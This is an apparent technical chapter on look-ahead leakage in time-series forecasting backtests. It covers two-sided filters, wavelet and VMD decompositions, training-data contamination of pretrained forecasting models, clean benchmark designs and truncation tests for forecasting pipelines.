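The Hampel filter, a common rule for outliers, replaces any value that lies too far from the median of a window centred on it. Because the window includes later values, the filter removes jumps that later reverse and keeps those that last. Deleting the reversed jumps by hand before running a Kalman filter leaks future information in the same way.

A window that ends on the day being filtered uses no future values, but it reacts more slowly to real changes. After a large jump to a new level, the median of a seven-day trailing window reaches that level only on the fourth day, so the filter replaces the first three days of real sales. Fixed caps, such as the 99th percentile, should also be calculated from past data.

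The outcomes used for scoring should not be cleaned. If a method's errors have variance 1 on 99% of days and 100 on the other 1%, its MSE is 1.99. Deleting the high-variance days would lower it to 1.

For seasonal adjustment, suppose December sales equal a fixed level plus independent noise with variance 1. Forecasting the fifth December from the average of the first four gives an MSE of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. If the average also includes the fifth December, it contains a fifth of that month's noise, and the MSE falls to 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The false skill is 1 − 0.8/1.25 = 0.36. With twenty years of data it would be about 0.10, so this leak matters most for short records.

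Official seasonally adjusted series have the same problem. The X-11 method in the US Census Bureau's X-13ARIMA-SEATS program uses centred moving averages, and the program can first extend the series with forecasts so that the averages reach the latest months. As real figures replace those forecasts, the adjusted values for past months change, even if nobody revises the raw data. A backtest needs the adjusted series as published at each origin. If no vintages exist, the analyst can rerun the adjustment at each origin on the unadjusted data available then.

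### The Hodrick–Prescott filter

The simplest causal way to remove a trend is to take differences, y(t) − y(t−1), which requires no estimation. A straight line fitted to the whole record leaks future values, as a full-record mean does. Refitting the line at each forecast origin, using only the data available by then, avoids this.

Economists often want a trend that bends slowly. The Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter finds the trend τ that minimises

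Σ (y(t) − τ(t))² + λ Σ (τ(t+1) − 2τ(t) + τ(t−1))².

The first sum penalises the trend's distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in its slope. A larger λ makes the trend straighter, and the usual choice for quarterly data is 1,600. The remainder, y − τ, is the cycle or gap.

The filter is two-sided because it solves for all the trend values together. With λ = 1 and the series 10, 10, 17, a straight line fits the first two values exactly on day 2, so the trend is 10, 10 and the gap is 0. Adding day 3 changes the trend to 9, 12, 16. Day 2 now appears to be 2 below trend, but only because of the jump on day 3.

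A random walk shows how much such a gap can inflate a forecast's apparent skill. Suppose quarterly output is a random walk with steps of variance 1, so that nobody can forecast its changes. In the middle of a long record, the HP trend is a weighted average with symmetric weights that add up to 1. The current quarter has a weight of about 0.056, and the later quarters together have half the rest, 0.472. Output in every later quarter includes next quarter's step, so that step enters today's gap with a weight of −0.472. The variance of the gap is about 1.68, so a regression of the next step on the gap has a false skill of 0.472²/1.68 = 0.13. For the change over the next eight quarters, the false skill is 0.42.

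The one-sided version removes this leak:

1. At each date, run the filter on the data available then.
2. Keep only the last value of the trend and store it under that date.
3. Never replace it when later data arrive.

The random walk's false skill is then 0. But the newest trend value is estimated without later data, and the current observation carries about 20% of the weight instead of under 6%. The one-sided trend therefore follows recent movements too closely, and its gap can differ a lot from the one economists calculate years later.

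### How much output gaps change afterwards

Orphanides and van Norden measured this difference for several ways of estimating the US output gap. They separated the effects of revised data, parameters estimated on the full record, and later observations. For state-space models, they isolated the effect of later observations by comparing filtered and smoothed estimates that used the same data and parameters.

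The HP filter with a fixed λ has no parameters to estimate, so only revised data and later observations can change its gap. Across the methods, Orphanides and van Norden found that the total revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the problem came from the unreliability of the estimated trend at the end of the sample, not from revised data. A backtest that uses vintage data but takes its gaps from a filter run on the full record therefore fixes only the smaller problem.

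James Hamilton argues in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018) that the filter creates patterns with no basis in the data, including at the end of the sample. For a random walk, even the one-sided gap is partly predictable from its own past, because it is a weighted sum of recent steps. This predictability is a good reason not to present success at forecasting the gap as success at forecasting the economy, though it isn't look-ahead leakage.

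Hamilton's alternative for quarterly data regresses each value on the four most recent values known eight quarters earlier and treats the residual as the cycle. This too is causal only if the analyst fits the regression on past data.

In reply, Drehmann and Yetman defended one use of the filter in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter – at least to generate credit gaps*, a Bank for International Settlements paper. They tested how well the gap between credit and its one-sided HP trend warns of banking crises. Hamilton's regression did poorly in real time when they fitted it to each country separately, but it slightly outperformed the HP gap when all countries shared the same coefficients. Their result supports judging a one-sided filter by how well its output forecasts, a different standard from whether it finds the true cycle.

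### Filters run forwards and backwards

Engineers use frequency filters to remove fast fluctuations from a signal. Running a filter forwards delays the signal, so they often run the filter over the output in reverse to cancel the delay. In the Python library SciPy, `filtfilt` runs the filter in both directions, while `lfilter` runs it forwards only.

The backward pass brings in the future. Suppose the filter is exponential smoothing with a gain of 1/2, and the input is white noise with variance 1. After both passes, the output is

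e(t)/3 + (e(t−1) + e(t+1))/6 + (e(t−2) + e(t+2))/12 + …

Its variance is 5/27, so a regression of e(t+1) on this output alone has a false skill of (1/6)²/(5/27) = 0.15. If the model also receives the raw history, it can subtract the past terms, and the false skill rises to 0.75.

Running the filter only forwards reduces the false skill to 0, but the output then lags by about one day on average. A stronger filter would lag more. No causal filter can remove this delay the way the backward pass does, although a model that also receives the latest raw values can partly compensate for it.

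### How a decomposition leaks

A decomposition splits a series into components that add up to the original, typically a slow one and several faster ones. Forecasters hope that each component will be easier to predict than the whole. Wavelet transforms split the series by applying short filters at several time scales.

The simplest wavelet filter, the Haar filter, has a causal and a two-sided version. The causal one, known as the à trous algorithm, gives

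slow part = (x(t) + x(t−1))/2

fast part = (x(t) − x(t−1))/2.

The two-sided version, a multiresolution analysis, gives

slow part S(t) = (x(t−1) + 2x(t) + x(t+1))/4

fast part = (−x(t−1) + 2x(t) − x(t+1))/4.

Both pairs add up to x(t), and a reader could not tell from a plot which is which. But a model can recover the next value exactly from the two-sided slow part, because x(t+1) = 4S(t) − 2x(t) − x(t−1), just as it could from a centred average.

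If an analyst decomposes the whole series and then splits it, the last training inputs contain test values. More damagingly, every test input contains the outcome it is meant to forecast. Longer filters and more time scales extend the reach. Quilty (2018), in *An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework for addressing nonlinearity, multiscale change*, gives the number of affected values at each end of the record as

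(2ᴶ − 1)(L − 1) + 1,

where L is the length of the filter and J the number of levels. A filter of length 14 with six levels affects 820 values. One published rainfall study used a filter of length 102 with three levels, which affects 708 values, on a record of about 350 months. Every value it used was therefore affected. It reported a coefficient of determination of 0.89 on its validation data.

With a causal transform, the affected values are only at the start of the record, where the filter needs data from before the first observation. Quilty recommends discarding them.

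Splitting the series first and decomposing each part separately doesn't prevent leakage. A two-sided filter still needs values beyond the ends of each part, and standard wavelet software often takes them from the opposite end of the same part. The last training components then depend on values from the start of the training period, and the first test components depend on values from the end of the test period. Away from the ends, each input still depends on the value it is used to predict.

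Other decompositions have the same fault. The empirical wavelet transform chooses its frequency bands from the series itself, then filters out one component, or mode, per band. Nikseresht proves that its modes are always two-sided:

1. Each filter treats positive and negative frequencies alike and shifts nothing in time, so its weights on past and future values are mirror images.
2. If all the weights on future values were 0, those on past values would be 0 too, and the filter could only multiply the current value by a constant.
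3. Such a filter would pass every frequency equally, but each of these filters passes one band and blocks others. Some future weights must therefore differ from 0.

The proof assumes fixed bands. Choosing the bands from the whole record would introduce a second leak, so Nikseresht sets them once on the training sample.

In *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (Niyogi, 2023), decomposing Indian summer monsoon rainfall for 1871–1901 and then adding 1902 and 1903 one at a time visibly changed a component's values for earlier years.

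### What leaky wavelets did to hydrology forecasts

Hydrologists have made heavy use of such hybrids of decomposition and machine learning. Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, criticised decomposing the whole observed series first. They used two comparative experiments and a mathematical derivation to show that this puts future values into the inputs, both with wavelets and with singular spectrum analysis, which builds components from overlapping stretches of the series. The models looked accurate in the backtest but could make large errors in practice.

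Quilty and Adamowski (2018), in *Addressing the incorrect usage of wavelet-based hydrological and water resources forecasting models*, followed with an experiment on Montreal's daily water demand, which also forms a chapter of Quilty's thesis. Their score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which equals measured skill relative to the mean of the observed values. For forecasts one day ahead, it came to:

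| Method | Skill |
|---|---|
| Random walk (repeat the last value) | 0.844 |
| Linear regression, no wavelets | 0.842 |
| Best nonlinear model, no wavelets | 0.894 |
| Linear regression with causal wavelets | 0.916 |
| Linear regression with two-sided wavelets | 0.940 |

The last two rows use the same filter, number of levels and type of model. The gap between 0.916 and 0.940 means that the two-sided version had an MSE almost 30% lower.

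Even this understates the leak. The two-sided model made almost no errors until the last days of the record, where it had no future values to use and its forecasts failed badly. Excluding those days, its skill was close to 1. A live forecaster always works at the end of the record, so the failed forecasts better indicate how the model would perform in use.

For this comparison, Quilty and Adamowski decomposed the training data alone, then decomposed the training and validation data together to get the validation inputs. This kept validation values out of the training inputs, but that is not enough to prevent leakage. The model learned during training to use the next value contained in its inputs, and the validation inputs also contained the next value.

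The causal result of 0.916 is probably a little too high, because Quilty and Adamowski fitted 14,420 models across five horizons and reported the best of each type on the validation period. Causal wavelets clearly helped the linear regression, but the nonlinear models were often as good without them, and sometimes better.

### Repairs and what they cost

Causal wavelets avoid leakage with the least computation, because one pass over the series produces every input, but their slow components lag behind the series. With a three-level Haar filter, the slow component is the average of the last eight daily values, so it lags by three and a half days.

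Methods that have no causal version need a new decomposition for each forecast. Gao and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- **Moving window.** Decompose only the values that the model takes as input.
- **Walk-forward decomposition.** Decompose a longer stretch ending at the forecast origin and give the model only the last part of each component.
- **Padding.** Train a simple model to forecast the next few values, attach them to the end of the series, and then decompose.

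Gao and colleagues chose the walk-forward version, which has an advantage over the moving window. Decomposition distorts the components at both ends of the decomposed stretch, and a longer stretch keeps the older distorted end out of the model's inputs. The newest end, which usually matters most, remains distorted.

How badly depends on what replaces the missing next value. For the two-sided Haar slow part of a random walk, in a window of 336 values, the error in the newest component compared with its eventual value is:

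| Replacement for x(t+1) | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Forecast, here the last value | 0.06 |
| Mirror image, x(t−1) | 0.13 |
| First value in the window | 21 |

None of these replacements leaks future values, but the last one, which wraps the window into a circle, can badly distort the newest value. A poor forecast may come from how the software treats the ends of the window, which is worth checking before blaming the forecasting model.

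Padding with a good forecast distorts the result least, but it adds no information. Suppose a model has learned the leaky formula 4S(t) − 2x(t) − x(t−1), and in live use the analyst pads the series with a forecast f of x(t+1). The slow part S(t) becomes (x(t−1) + 2x(t) + f)/4, so the formula returns exactly f, and the elaborate model does no better than the simple one that supplied the padding.

To avoid training a model on future values, the analyst has to run a separate decomposition for each training row, using only the data that would have been available at that time. The same rule applies to filling gaps.

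Niyogi's repair goes further and works like the one-sided HP filter. It decomposes the series up to each year, keeps only the last value of each component, and joins these values into a new series for each component. Adding a year no longer changes earlier values. However, every stored value comes from the end of a decomposition, where the components are distorted, so the new components are rougher than the originals.

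### VMDNet, step by step

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *VMDNet*, build an electricity-demand forecaster around the moving-window repair. It uses variational mode decomposition (VMD), which splits a series into K modes, each concentrated around its own frequency. A penalty α controls how narrow each mode's range of frequencies is. For each forecast, the procedure is:

1. Take the last 336 hourly demand values, ending at the forecast origin.
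2. Run VMD on these values alone. This gives K modes of 336 values and a central frequency for each mode.
3. Combine each mode with its central frequency and with calendar information.
4. Pass each mode through its own small convolutional network.
5. Combine the K outputs into a forecast for the next 96, 192 or 336 hours.

Training windows go through the same steps as test windows. Within a window, a mode's value at hour 100 depends on demand at hour 200, but this is not leakage because both hours precede the forecast.

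Because VMD runs afresh on each short window, the mode that represents the daily cycle may have a somewhat different frequency from one window to the next. Feng and colleagues include the central frequency as an input to help the network handle this variation. Removing that input raised the MSE by 5.6%.

Choosing the settings K and α can also leak future information. For each K between 2 and 15, Feng and colleagues search for the α that makes the modes overlap least. They then pick the K whose modes a simple autoregression forecasts best, with a penalty for using many modes. They repeat the search 20 times and choose among the results on the validation set, but they don't specify which part of the record the search decomposes. Anyone who reuses the method should make sure that the search uses only data from before the test period.

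On demand data from Poland, New England and New South Wales between January 2021 and June 2024, VMDNet outperformed six other neural forecasters in eight of nine combinations of data set and horizon. Removing the decomposition for the longest horizon in Poland raised the MSE from 0.231 to 0.249, or by 7.8%, with standard deviations across runs of 0.007 and 0.004. Merging the separate networks into one raised it more, by 18.6%.

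Variational mode decomposition (VMD) took 1.72 of the 1.85 milliseconds per forecast on the hardware tested. At that speed, decomposing a separate window for each of the 30,216 hours in a data set would take under a minute, so computing time is no longer a strong reason to decompose the whole series at once.

### Results that look too good

Other studies with a causal design also find modest gains from decomposition. In Nikseresht's tests, the empirical wavelet transform lowered a relative error measure in all 30 comparisons, by 3% to 11%. An improvement many times larger is a reason to look for a leak, even in a study designed to prevent one.

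Nikseresht's overall accuracy needs such a check. The full system forecasts tourist arrivals in Hong Kong one month ahead with an average percentage error of 0.3–0.7%, while an earlier study of four of the same five markets reported 3–8% over a different test period. Nikseresht proves that no future value can enter a forecast if the pipeline follows the stated steps, but the proof can't show that the code follows them. A sensible first step would be to check how the code interpolates monthly figures onto a finer time grid.

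Niyogi's result is even stranger, because monsoon rainfall has almost no correlation from one year to the next, yet the model, which uses only past rainfall, has a reported skill of 0.95 in walk-forward forecasts. The stored components for each year add up exactly to that year's rainfall, so if the inputs and targets were misaligned by one year, the model could get the answer by adding up its inputs.

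## Checking what a pretrained forecasting model has already seen

The safeguards described so far apply to the data that the analyst handles, but not to the data used to train a pretrained model. A pretrained forecasting model, such as Chronos or TimesFM, is a neural network that its developers train once on a large collection of time series from many fields. Users then give it the recent history of a new series and get a forecast without training it further, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

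A pretrained model's weights can leak later data into a backtest even if every input stops at the forecast origin. In the earlier stock-return example, the model that forecast January 2010 had been trained on data through 2015.

Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage, as opposed to feature leakage, which enters through the inputs. An analyst can remove feature leakage by correcting the inputs, but removing parametric leakage requires a different model or later test dates.

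Leakage can come from the test series itself or from related series covering the same dates. With a language model, it can also come from text that describes the outcome. If the training text includes articles about the pandemic, telling the model to forecast air travel as if it were January 2020 doesn't remove what it learned from them.

### How test data get into the training collection

Model developers and benchmark designers draw on the same public archives. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer and colleagues traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the datasets had not been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Australian Electricity Demand, for example, is training data for Lag-Llama and test data for Chronos.

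Searching for a dataset's name misses many overlaps. The Elecdemand dataset, for example, is part of Australian Electricity Demand with every value divided by 1,000. Chronos was trained on solar output from all US states, and the GIFT-Eval benchmark tests models on the Alabama part of that data, at frequencies that only partly match. Meyer and colleagues argue that hourly and daily versions of one series should count as overlapping because they are closely correlated, but not all developers agree.

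A model can learn about the test period from related series even if it never trained on the series it forecasts. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which two models forecast metro ridership after training only on data from buses, trains and roads. The first model's training data stopped before the test period, while the second's continued through it. The second model's mean absolute error was 248, 43% lower than the first model's 439.

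In the Madrid case, almost all the training series were closely related to the target. Meyer and colleagues then tried a case where the leaked values made up less than 1% of the training data. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. When the training data for the indices ran through 2020 instead of stopping in 2019, the forecast error up to 1 May was 12% lower on average, and lower in eight of ten training runs. The extra data made no difference to the error after 1 May.

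All ten runs forecast the same crash, so the 12% may not carry over to other events. One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, which covers the same market as the S&P 500. The researchers also tuned the leaky version on stock prices from late 2020, which may explain part of the gap.

### How much the overlap can improve a score

Meyer and colleagues found that one published benchmark had mistakenly included three datasets that some of its models were pretrained on. They report that these models' MSE on the three datasets was 47% to 184% lower than that of the best models that hadn't seen them, compared with 0.3% to 14% lower on clean datasets. The 184% figure can't be correct as stated, because MSE can't be negative and so can't be more than 100% lower.

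The calculation behind these figures isn't shown. They would make sense if they describe how much higher the other models' MSE was than the pretrained model's. An MSE that is 184% higher is 2.84 times as large, so the pretrained model's MSE would be 1 − 1/2.84 = 65% lower. On that reading, the reduction was 32% to 65% on the overlapping datasets and 0.3% to 12% on the clean ones. Some of the difference between the two groups may still come from the datasets, since pretrained models may suit some series better than others.

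Comparing two versions of one model on the same datasets avoids that problem. Aksu and colleagues, who built GIFT-Eval, retrained the Moirai model on data that didn't overlap with their benchmark. In Meyer and colleagues' summary of the results, the original, leaky version had a lower mean absolute percentage error on average, by 4 points for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. The summary lists six pairs of figures twice, but dropping the repeats changes these averages by only about two points. The two versions' training data also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

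More recently, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They matched 299 stretches of daily US rainfall, value by value, to Chronos's training files, and compared them with 300 stretches from the same years, 2010 to 2014, that came from other gauges and were not in those files. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what happened.

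Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training data than on the other gauges. So did five models that had trained on neither group, according to their published data lists, which suggests that the gauges Chronos trained on are harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues could rule out that training on those gauges gave Chronos an advantage of more than about 5–6%.

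They also tested how often a model must train on a series before its forecasts of that series improve. They continued training six models on data with certain stretches repeated. An effect became detectable after 8 to 80 repetitions, depending on the model, except in Moirai, which never showed one. They estimated that Chronos's original training had included each day of the rainfall records only about once, not counting blends with other series.

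This result doesn't rule out leakage in pretrained models in general. The comparison gauges were typically 39 km from a gauge in the training data and recorded many of the same storms. The 5–6% limit therefore applies only to the extra benefit of training on a gauge's own record, not to the kind of leakage seen in Madrid. TimesFM also improved after training on near-copies and blends of a series, so related series may affect that model more.

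### How fev-bench treats leaked tasks

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, relies on developers, who must state for each task whether their model trained on any part of the dataset at the same frequency. If it did, the benchmark replaces the model's result with that of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest univariate model without any overlap when the benchmark came out.

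Dropping leaked tasks only for the model that trained on them would mean scoring models on different tasks, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark each time a model with leakage is submitted. The substitution avoids both problems and gives developers a reason not to train on the test data.

The substitution also pulls a model's score towards that of Chronos-Bolt, so a model that does worse than Chronos-Bolt on a leaked task gains from it. Moirai-2.0 had 28 leaked tasks, more than any other model listed, and its overall skill score was 39.3%, against 38.9% for Chronos-Bolt. But when Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks that leaked for any other model, the ranking of the remaining models stayed the same.

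The larger weakness is that developers don't have to report resampled versions of a dataset or related series from the same dates, because neither counts as leakage under the reporting rules.

### Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff

Test dates after the end of the training data avoid all these leaks, and comparing them with earlier dates can show whether a model had an unfair advantage. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, did this with TimesX, a benchmark that pairs time series with text about relevant events. They tested two language models and two numerical forecasting models on 120 series of Google search trends, before and after June 2024, the language models' knowledge cutoff. The errors are mean absolute scaled errors, which divide a model's error by that of a simple forecast:

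| Model | Type | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | language | 0.514 | 0.594 | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | language | 0.606 | 0.681 | 12.4% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | numerical | 0.563 | 0.573 | 1.8% |
| Moirai-2.0 | numerical | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.7% |

(Liu and colleagues give Gemini's increase as 14.81%, which doesn't match their own error figures.)

Liu and colleagues say the numerical models' documented training data rule out leakage in either period. These models' errors hardly changed between the two periods, so the later one was probably not much harder. Gemini's error was 9% below that of TimesFM before the cutoff and 4% above it afterwards, so someone choosing between them on the earlier data would have picked the model that did worse later.

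An analyst can run the same kind of check on any pretrained model:

1. Get the list of training data and the last date in each source. This may take reading the paper, its appendix and the code. Include any data used for fine-tuning.
2. Take the latest of these dates across all the models being compared as the cutoff. If a developer doesn't publish a date, use the day when that exact version of the model came out.
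3. Measure accuracy only on forecasts whose whole target period falls after the cutoff. The inputs can reach back before it.
4. Run the same rolling-origin evaluation on a similar period before the cutoff, covering the same seasons. Include a control that can't have leaked in either period, such as exponential smoothing refitted at each origin.
5. Divide the model's error by the control's in each period and compare the two ratios.

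With TimesFM as the control, Gemini's ratio rises 14%, from 0.91 to 1.04. This is a better estimate of the leak than the raw 15.6% because it allows for the slightly harder period.

A control matters more when the difficulty of forecasting changes a lot between periods. In the rainfall study, Chronos's cross-entropy was about 8% lower for stretches starting in June 2024 or later than for those from 2010 to 2014, at gauges from the same pool, because the later rainfall was easier to forecast. Without a control, a leak that lowered cross-entropy on the earlier data by a similar amount would have gone undetected.

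The control has to respond to the same changes as the model being tested. Numerical models can't read the text in TimesX, so their accuracy wouldn't show whether that text became less useful after June 2024. A model can also lose accuracy after its cutoff because newer data differ from its training data. That decline should be gradual, whereas the benefit of having trained on the outcomes should end at the cutoff.

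### Test data that no model has trained on

The period after a new model's cutoff may be only a few weeks long. Benchmark designers have three other ways to get clean test data, each with drawbacks.

Organisers can withhold the outcomes, as Kaggle competitions do. Shchur and colleagues point out that they must then limit the number of submissions and can't show errors for individual series, so developers don't learn where their models fail. Withholding the outcomes also doesn't prevent leakage from related public series covering the same dates, which a model may have seen in training.

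Benchmark designers can collect fresh datasets. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) assembled 50 of them, with 98 forecasting tasks. Anyone can use such a benchmark immediately and examine every error, but later models can train on it. TimesX instead automates the collection so that recent data can keep being added. The reported cost of the accompanying text is about $0.70 per series for each three months, or $133 for all 190 series.

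The strictest option is to register forecasts before the outcome exists. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that does this for 186 energy series. At a set time, the platform releases the history up to that moment, and it rejects any forecast uploaded after the next observation arrives. For some series, this gives participants less than 15 minutes. The platform scores the forecasts once the whole horizon has passed. *Impermanent* (2026) applies the same principle to software development activity on GitHub.

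Registering forecasts in advance rules out leakage from the target period through inputs, weights and the choice of method, but it is slow. A TS-Arena round takes one to three days, and a reliable ranking needs many rounds. Even after a simulated year, the confidence intervals of the leading models overlapped. Developers also can't rerun a past round with an improved model, so Shchur and colleagues see registered forecasts as a complement to ordinary benchmarks.

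The platform's published results for 2025 are a backtest that includes each model only from its release date. This keeps the test outcomes out of the weights, but nobody had committed to the forecasts in advance. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, makes this distinction explicit. Its main test uses dates after the models' release, with forecasts produced after the outcomes were known. A separate log records live forecasts, issued a few hours after midnight for the 96 hours starting at midnight. A strict test would exclude the first few hours, which had already passed when the forecasts were issued.

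### Detecting leakage from the model's behaviour

These checks are necessary because an analyst cannot reliably tell from a model's behaviour what it trained on. Low error alone does not show that a model has seen a dataset, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast anyway. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) train the model a little further on the suspect dataset. If the dataset was already in the training collection, they expect the error to fall quickly while the weights hardly move. They compare the result with reference models that have no time-series pretraining, to allow for datasets that are easy to learn.

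Across six pretrained models, the best version of the method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of leaked and clean datasets that a method classifies correctly. If the method never flagged a clean dataset as leaked, 0.60 would mean that it detected only one in five leaked datasets. Li and colleagues also ran it on the fresh datasets from *It's TIME*, and it correctly classified 97% of the cases as clean. A method that rarely flags any dataset would do equally well on that test.

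In the rainfall study, Yang and colleagues tried four detection scores based on the model's error. On the real gauges, all four had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than guessing. On exact copies that a model had trained on 320 times, all four had an AUC of at least 0.99. As of late 2026, detectors can find series that a model has trained on hundreds of times but not those it has trained on once or twice. An analyst who can't get the list of training data should test on dates after the model's release, regardless of a detector's result.

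## Testing a forecasting pipeline for leakage

An analyst can easily change a forecasting pipeline's input data and run it again, but usually can't change the data a pretrained model learned from. If later data don't influence a forecast, removing them from the input can't change the forecast.

### The truncation test

The basic test compares a run on the full record with runs on shortened versions of it:

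1. Choose several forecast origins.
2. Run the whole pipeline on the full record, and save every input and forecast it produces for each origin.
3. For each chosen origin, delete everything that arrived after it and run the whole pipeline again from the raw data.
4. Compare the new inputs and forecasts with the saved ones, for that origin and all earlier ones.
5. Treat any difference above a small tolerance as a failure and look for its cause.

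The whole pipeline includes filling gaps, scaling, choosing variables, tuning and fitting. The analyst should also delete files left over from earlier runs. Otherwise, the shortened run could load a scaling constant computed from the full record. Both runs would then use the same constant, and the test would pass despite the leak.

Many models use random numbers, so the analyst has to fix the random seed. Resetting it before each origin is safest, because a run on a longer record may draw more random numbers before reaching the same date. The tolerance allows for rounding, but some neural networks give slightly different results even with the same seed. For these, the analyst can run the shortened version twice and set the tolerance just above the difference between the two runs.

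Take the rye-loaf sales of 12 on Monday, nothing on Tuesday and Wednesday, and 14 on Thursday. With the origin on Wednesday evening, the test gives these results for different versions of Wednesday's input:

| Wednesday's input | Full record | Shortened record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed level | 12.5 | 11 | fails |
| Filtered level | 11 | 11 | passes |
| Sales, linear interpolation | 13.3 | 12 | fails |
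| Sales, last value carried forward | 12 | 12 | passes |

Interpolation has no later value to use on the shortened record, so the table assumes that the software repeats the last available value. A test with a Thursday evening origin would not detect leakage, because both runs would use the same four days.

The test also shows when the gap between training and test data is missing. On the shortened record, the newest training examples don't have outcomes yet, so the pipeline has to drop them. If the full run trains on them, its forecasts will differ from those of the shortened run.

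### Choosing the origins

Many leaks show up only at certain origins. In the earlier weekly-totals example, the analyst refits every 30 days and leaves out the gap, so the leak affects only six origins after each refit. A test at a random origin therefore has a 20% chance of exposing it. *Causify DataFlow* (2025), which describes a framework for machine learning on data streams, gives the chance of finding a leak with n independent random tests as 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the chance for one test. Testing five random origins would expose this leak 67% of the time, while testing a single origin on a refit day would always expose it.

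It is therefore better to place some origins deliberately:

- inside gaps, which is where interpolation leaks
- between a figure's first release and its revision
- on refit days and on the first day of the test period
- near the start of the record.

For origins near revisions, step 3 must delete values by issue date, as in an as-of query. Origins near the start of the record help find an indexing error described in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), a paper on an AI system that, among other tasks, writes formulas for predicting stock returns. If a formula uses the price from 200 days earlier, then on day 50 the index is −150. NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, counts negative indices from the end of the list, so it returns one of the latest prices in the record.

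Computing the inputs is usually much faster than fitting the model, so an analyst can often test the inputs at every date and run the full test only at the chosen origins.

### Altering the future instead of deleting it

The analyst can also keep the full record and change all values after the origin, as in the earlier test for imputation networks. Extreme values are preferable because they make even a leak with a tiny weight obvious. If Thursday's sales change from 14 to 1,000,000, for example, Wednesday's smoothed level jumps from 12.5 to 500,005.5.

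One replacement may not be enough to reveal a leak. Suppose an input is the larger of today's and tomorrow's sales. If tomorrow's sales are replaced with a very low number, the input equals today's sales, just as it would without a leak. The analyst should therefore try both very high and very low numbers, but none so large that some algorithms produce rounding errors in earlier values too.

Truncating the record reveals some leaks that altering later values can't. For example, an input that divides the day number by the length of the record depends on the record's final length, but not on any later value. Similarly, an input that marks whether a gap will end depends on whether a later observation exists, but not on its value.

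The detector in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* combines the two methods. It generates random-walk prices for several stocks, changes all rows after a test date, and rejects a formula if any earlier output moves by more than 10⁻¹⁰. It then cuts the data at several endpoints and compares the outputs again. Four language models also reviewed the code of the 30 formulas used in the paper's results and found no leakage. All 30 had already passed the detector, so this doesn't show whether the models would have detected a leak.

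### Finding the faulty step

When a test fails, the analyst can compare the output of every step in order. The first output that changes comes from the faulty step. In the rye-loaf example, the raw sales up to Wednesday and the filtered level stay the same while the smoothed level changes, so the fault is in the smoothing. The dates that change are another clue:

| What changes when later values change | Likely cause |
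|---|---|
| the last few dates before the origin | a centred window |
| only dates inside a gap | interpolation |
| all earlier dates, but less the further back they are | a smoother, or a filter run in both directions |
| all earlier dates, by the same amount or factor | a scaling constant from the full record |
| dates near the start of the record | a negative position in a list |
| the forecasts but not the inputs | training or tuning on later data |

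Altering one later value at a time shows how far ahead the leak reaches.

Some versions of the test also move the start of the data. *Causify DataFlow* recommends cutting the record into pieces of different lengths and comparing the results with a full run. A mismatch can then come from leakage, from a piece having too little history for the calculation, or from results that vary between runs. Keeping the start fixed rules out missing history as the cause, and fixing the random seed usually rules out variation between runs.

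### Leaks that truncation can't find

The test misses a leak that affects the full and truncated records equally, such as a value whose timestamp is too early. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* studies an archive that labels each electricity forecast with the start time of the weather model run behind it. The 06:00 UTC run of GFS, an American weather model, came out at about 09:33 UTC. The day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 British time, which is 08:50 UTC in summer. Both the full record and the record cut at closing time include the 06:00 run, so the test passes even though no trader had that run before the auction closed in summer.

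Choosing the latest run by its label selected an unpublished GFS run on 99.8% of summer days but only 0.6% of winter days, so a check of only winter dates would have found almost no leakage. Using publication times fixes this only if the closing time is also right. With a fixed closing time of 09:50 UTC year-round, the selected run was still unpublished on 98.9% of summer days. Publication delays also change over time. For one run of ICON, a German model, the median delay rose from 2.68 hours in late 2021 to 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026.

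Summary prices can have the same problem. Trading software often combines an hour or a day of trading into a "bar" with its opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. TradingView's *Strategy produces unrealistically good results by peeking into the future* describes a strategy that sells at a bar's highest price before the bar has finished. If the data file dates each bar by its opening time, truncation will keep that price.

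The only way to find such errors is to check when the data really arrived. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* reports a test that queried the archive every 60 seconds for one evening. Three new runs appeared 1, 9 and 36 seconds after their recorded publication times, so those times were probably reliable.

The truncation test also misses leakage from revisions that overwrite the original values, because both runs use the revised value. Downloading the same series twice, some months apart, can show that the source overwrites its data. In the British data, wind output for each of the 32 days before the first download had changed by the second download, about four months later. The median change was 0.9% among the values that changed. The auction prices hadn't changed. This comparison misses revisions made before the first download, so it can't show that a series is never revised.

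Pretrained weights are the same in both runs, and so are any settings the analyst chose after seeing test scores. A list of companies drawn up today is also the same, even though it leaves out companies that have since failed. Checking for these leaks requires the model's training dates and a record of how the analyst made each choice.

### Forecasting noise

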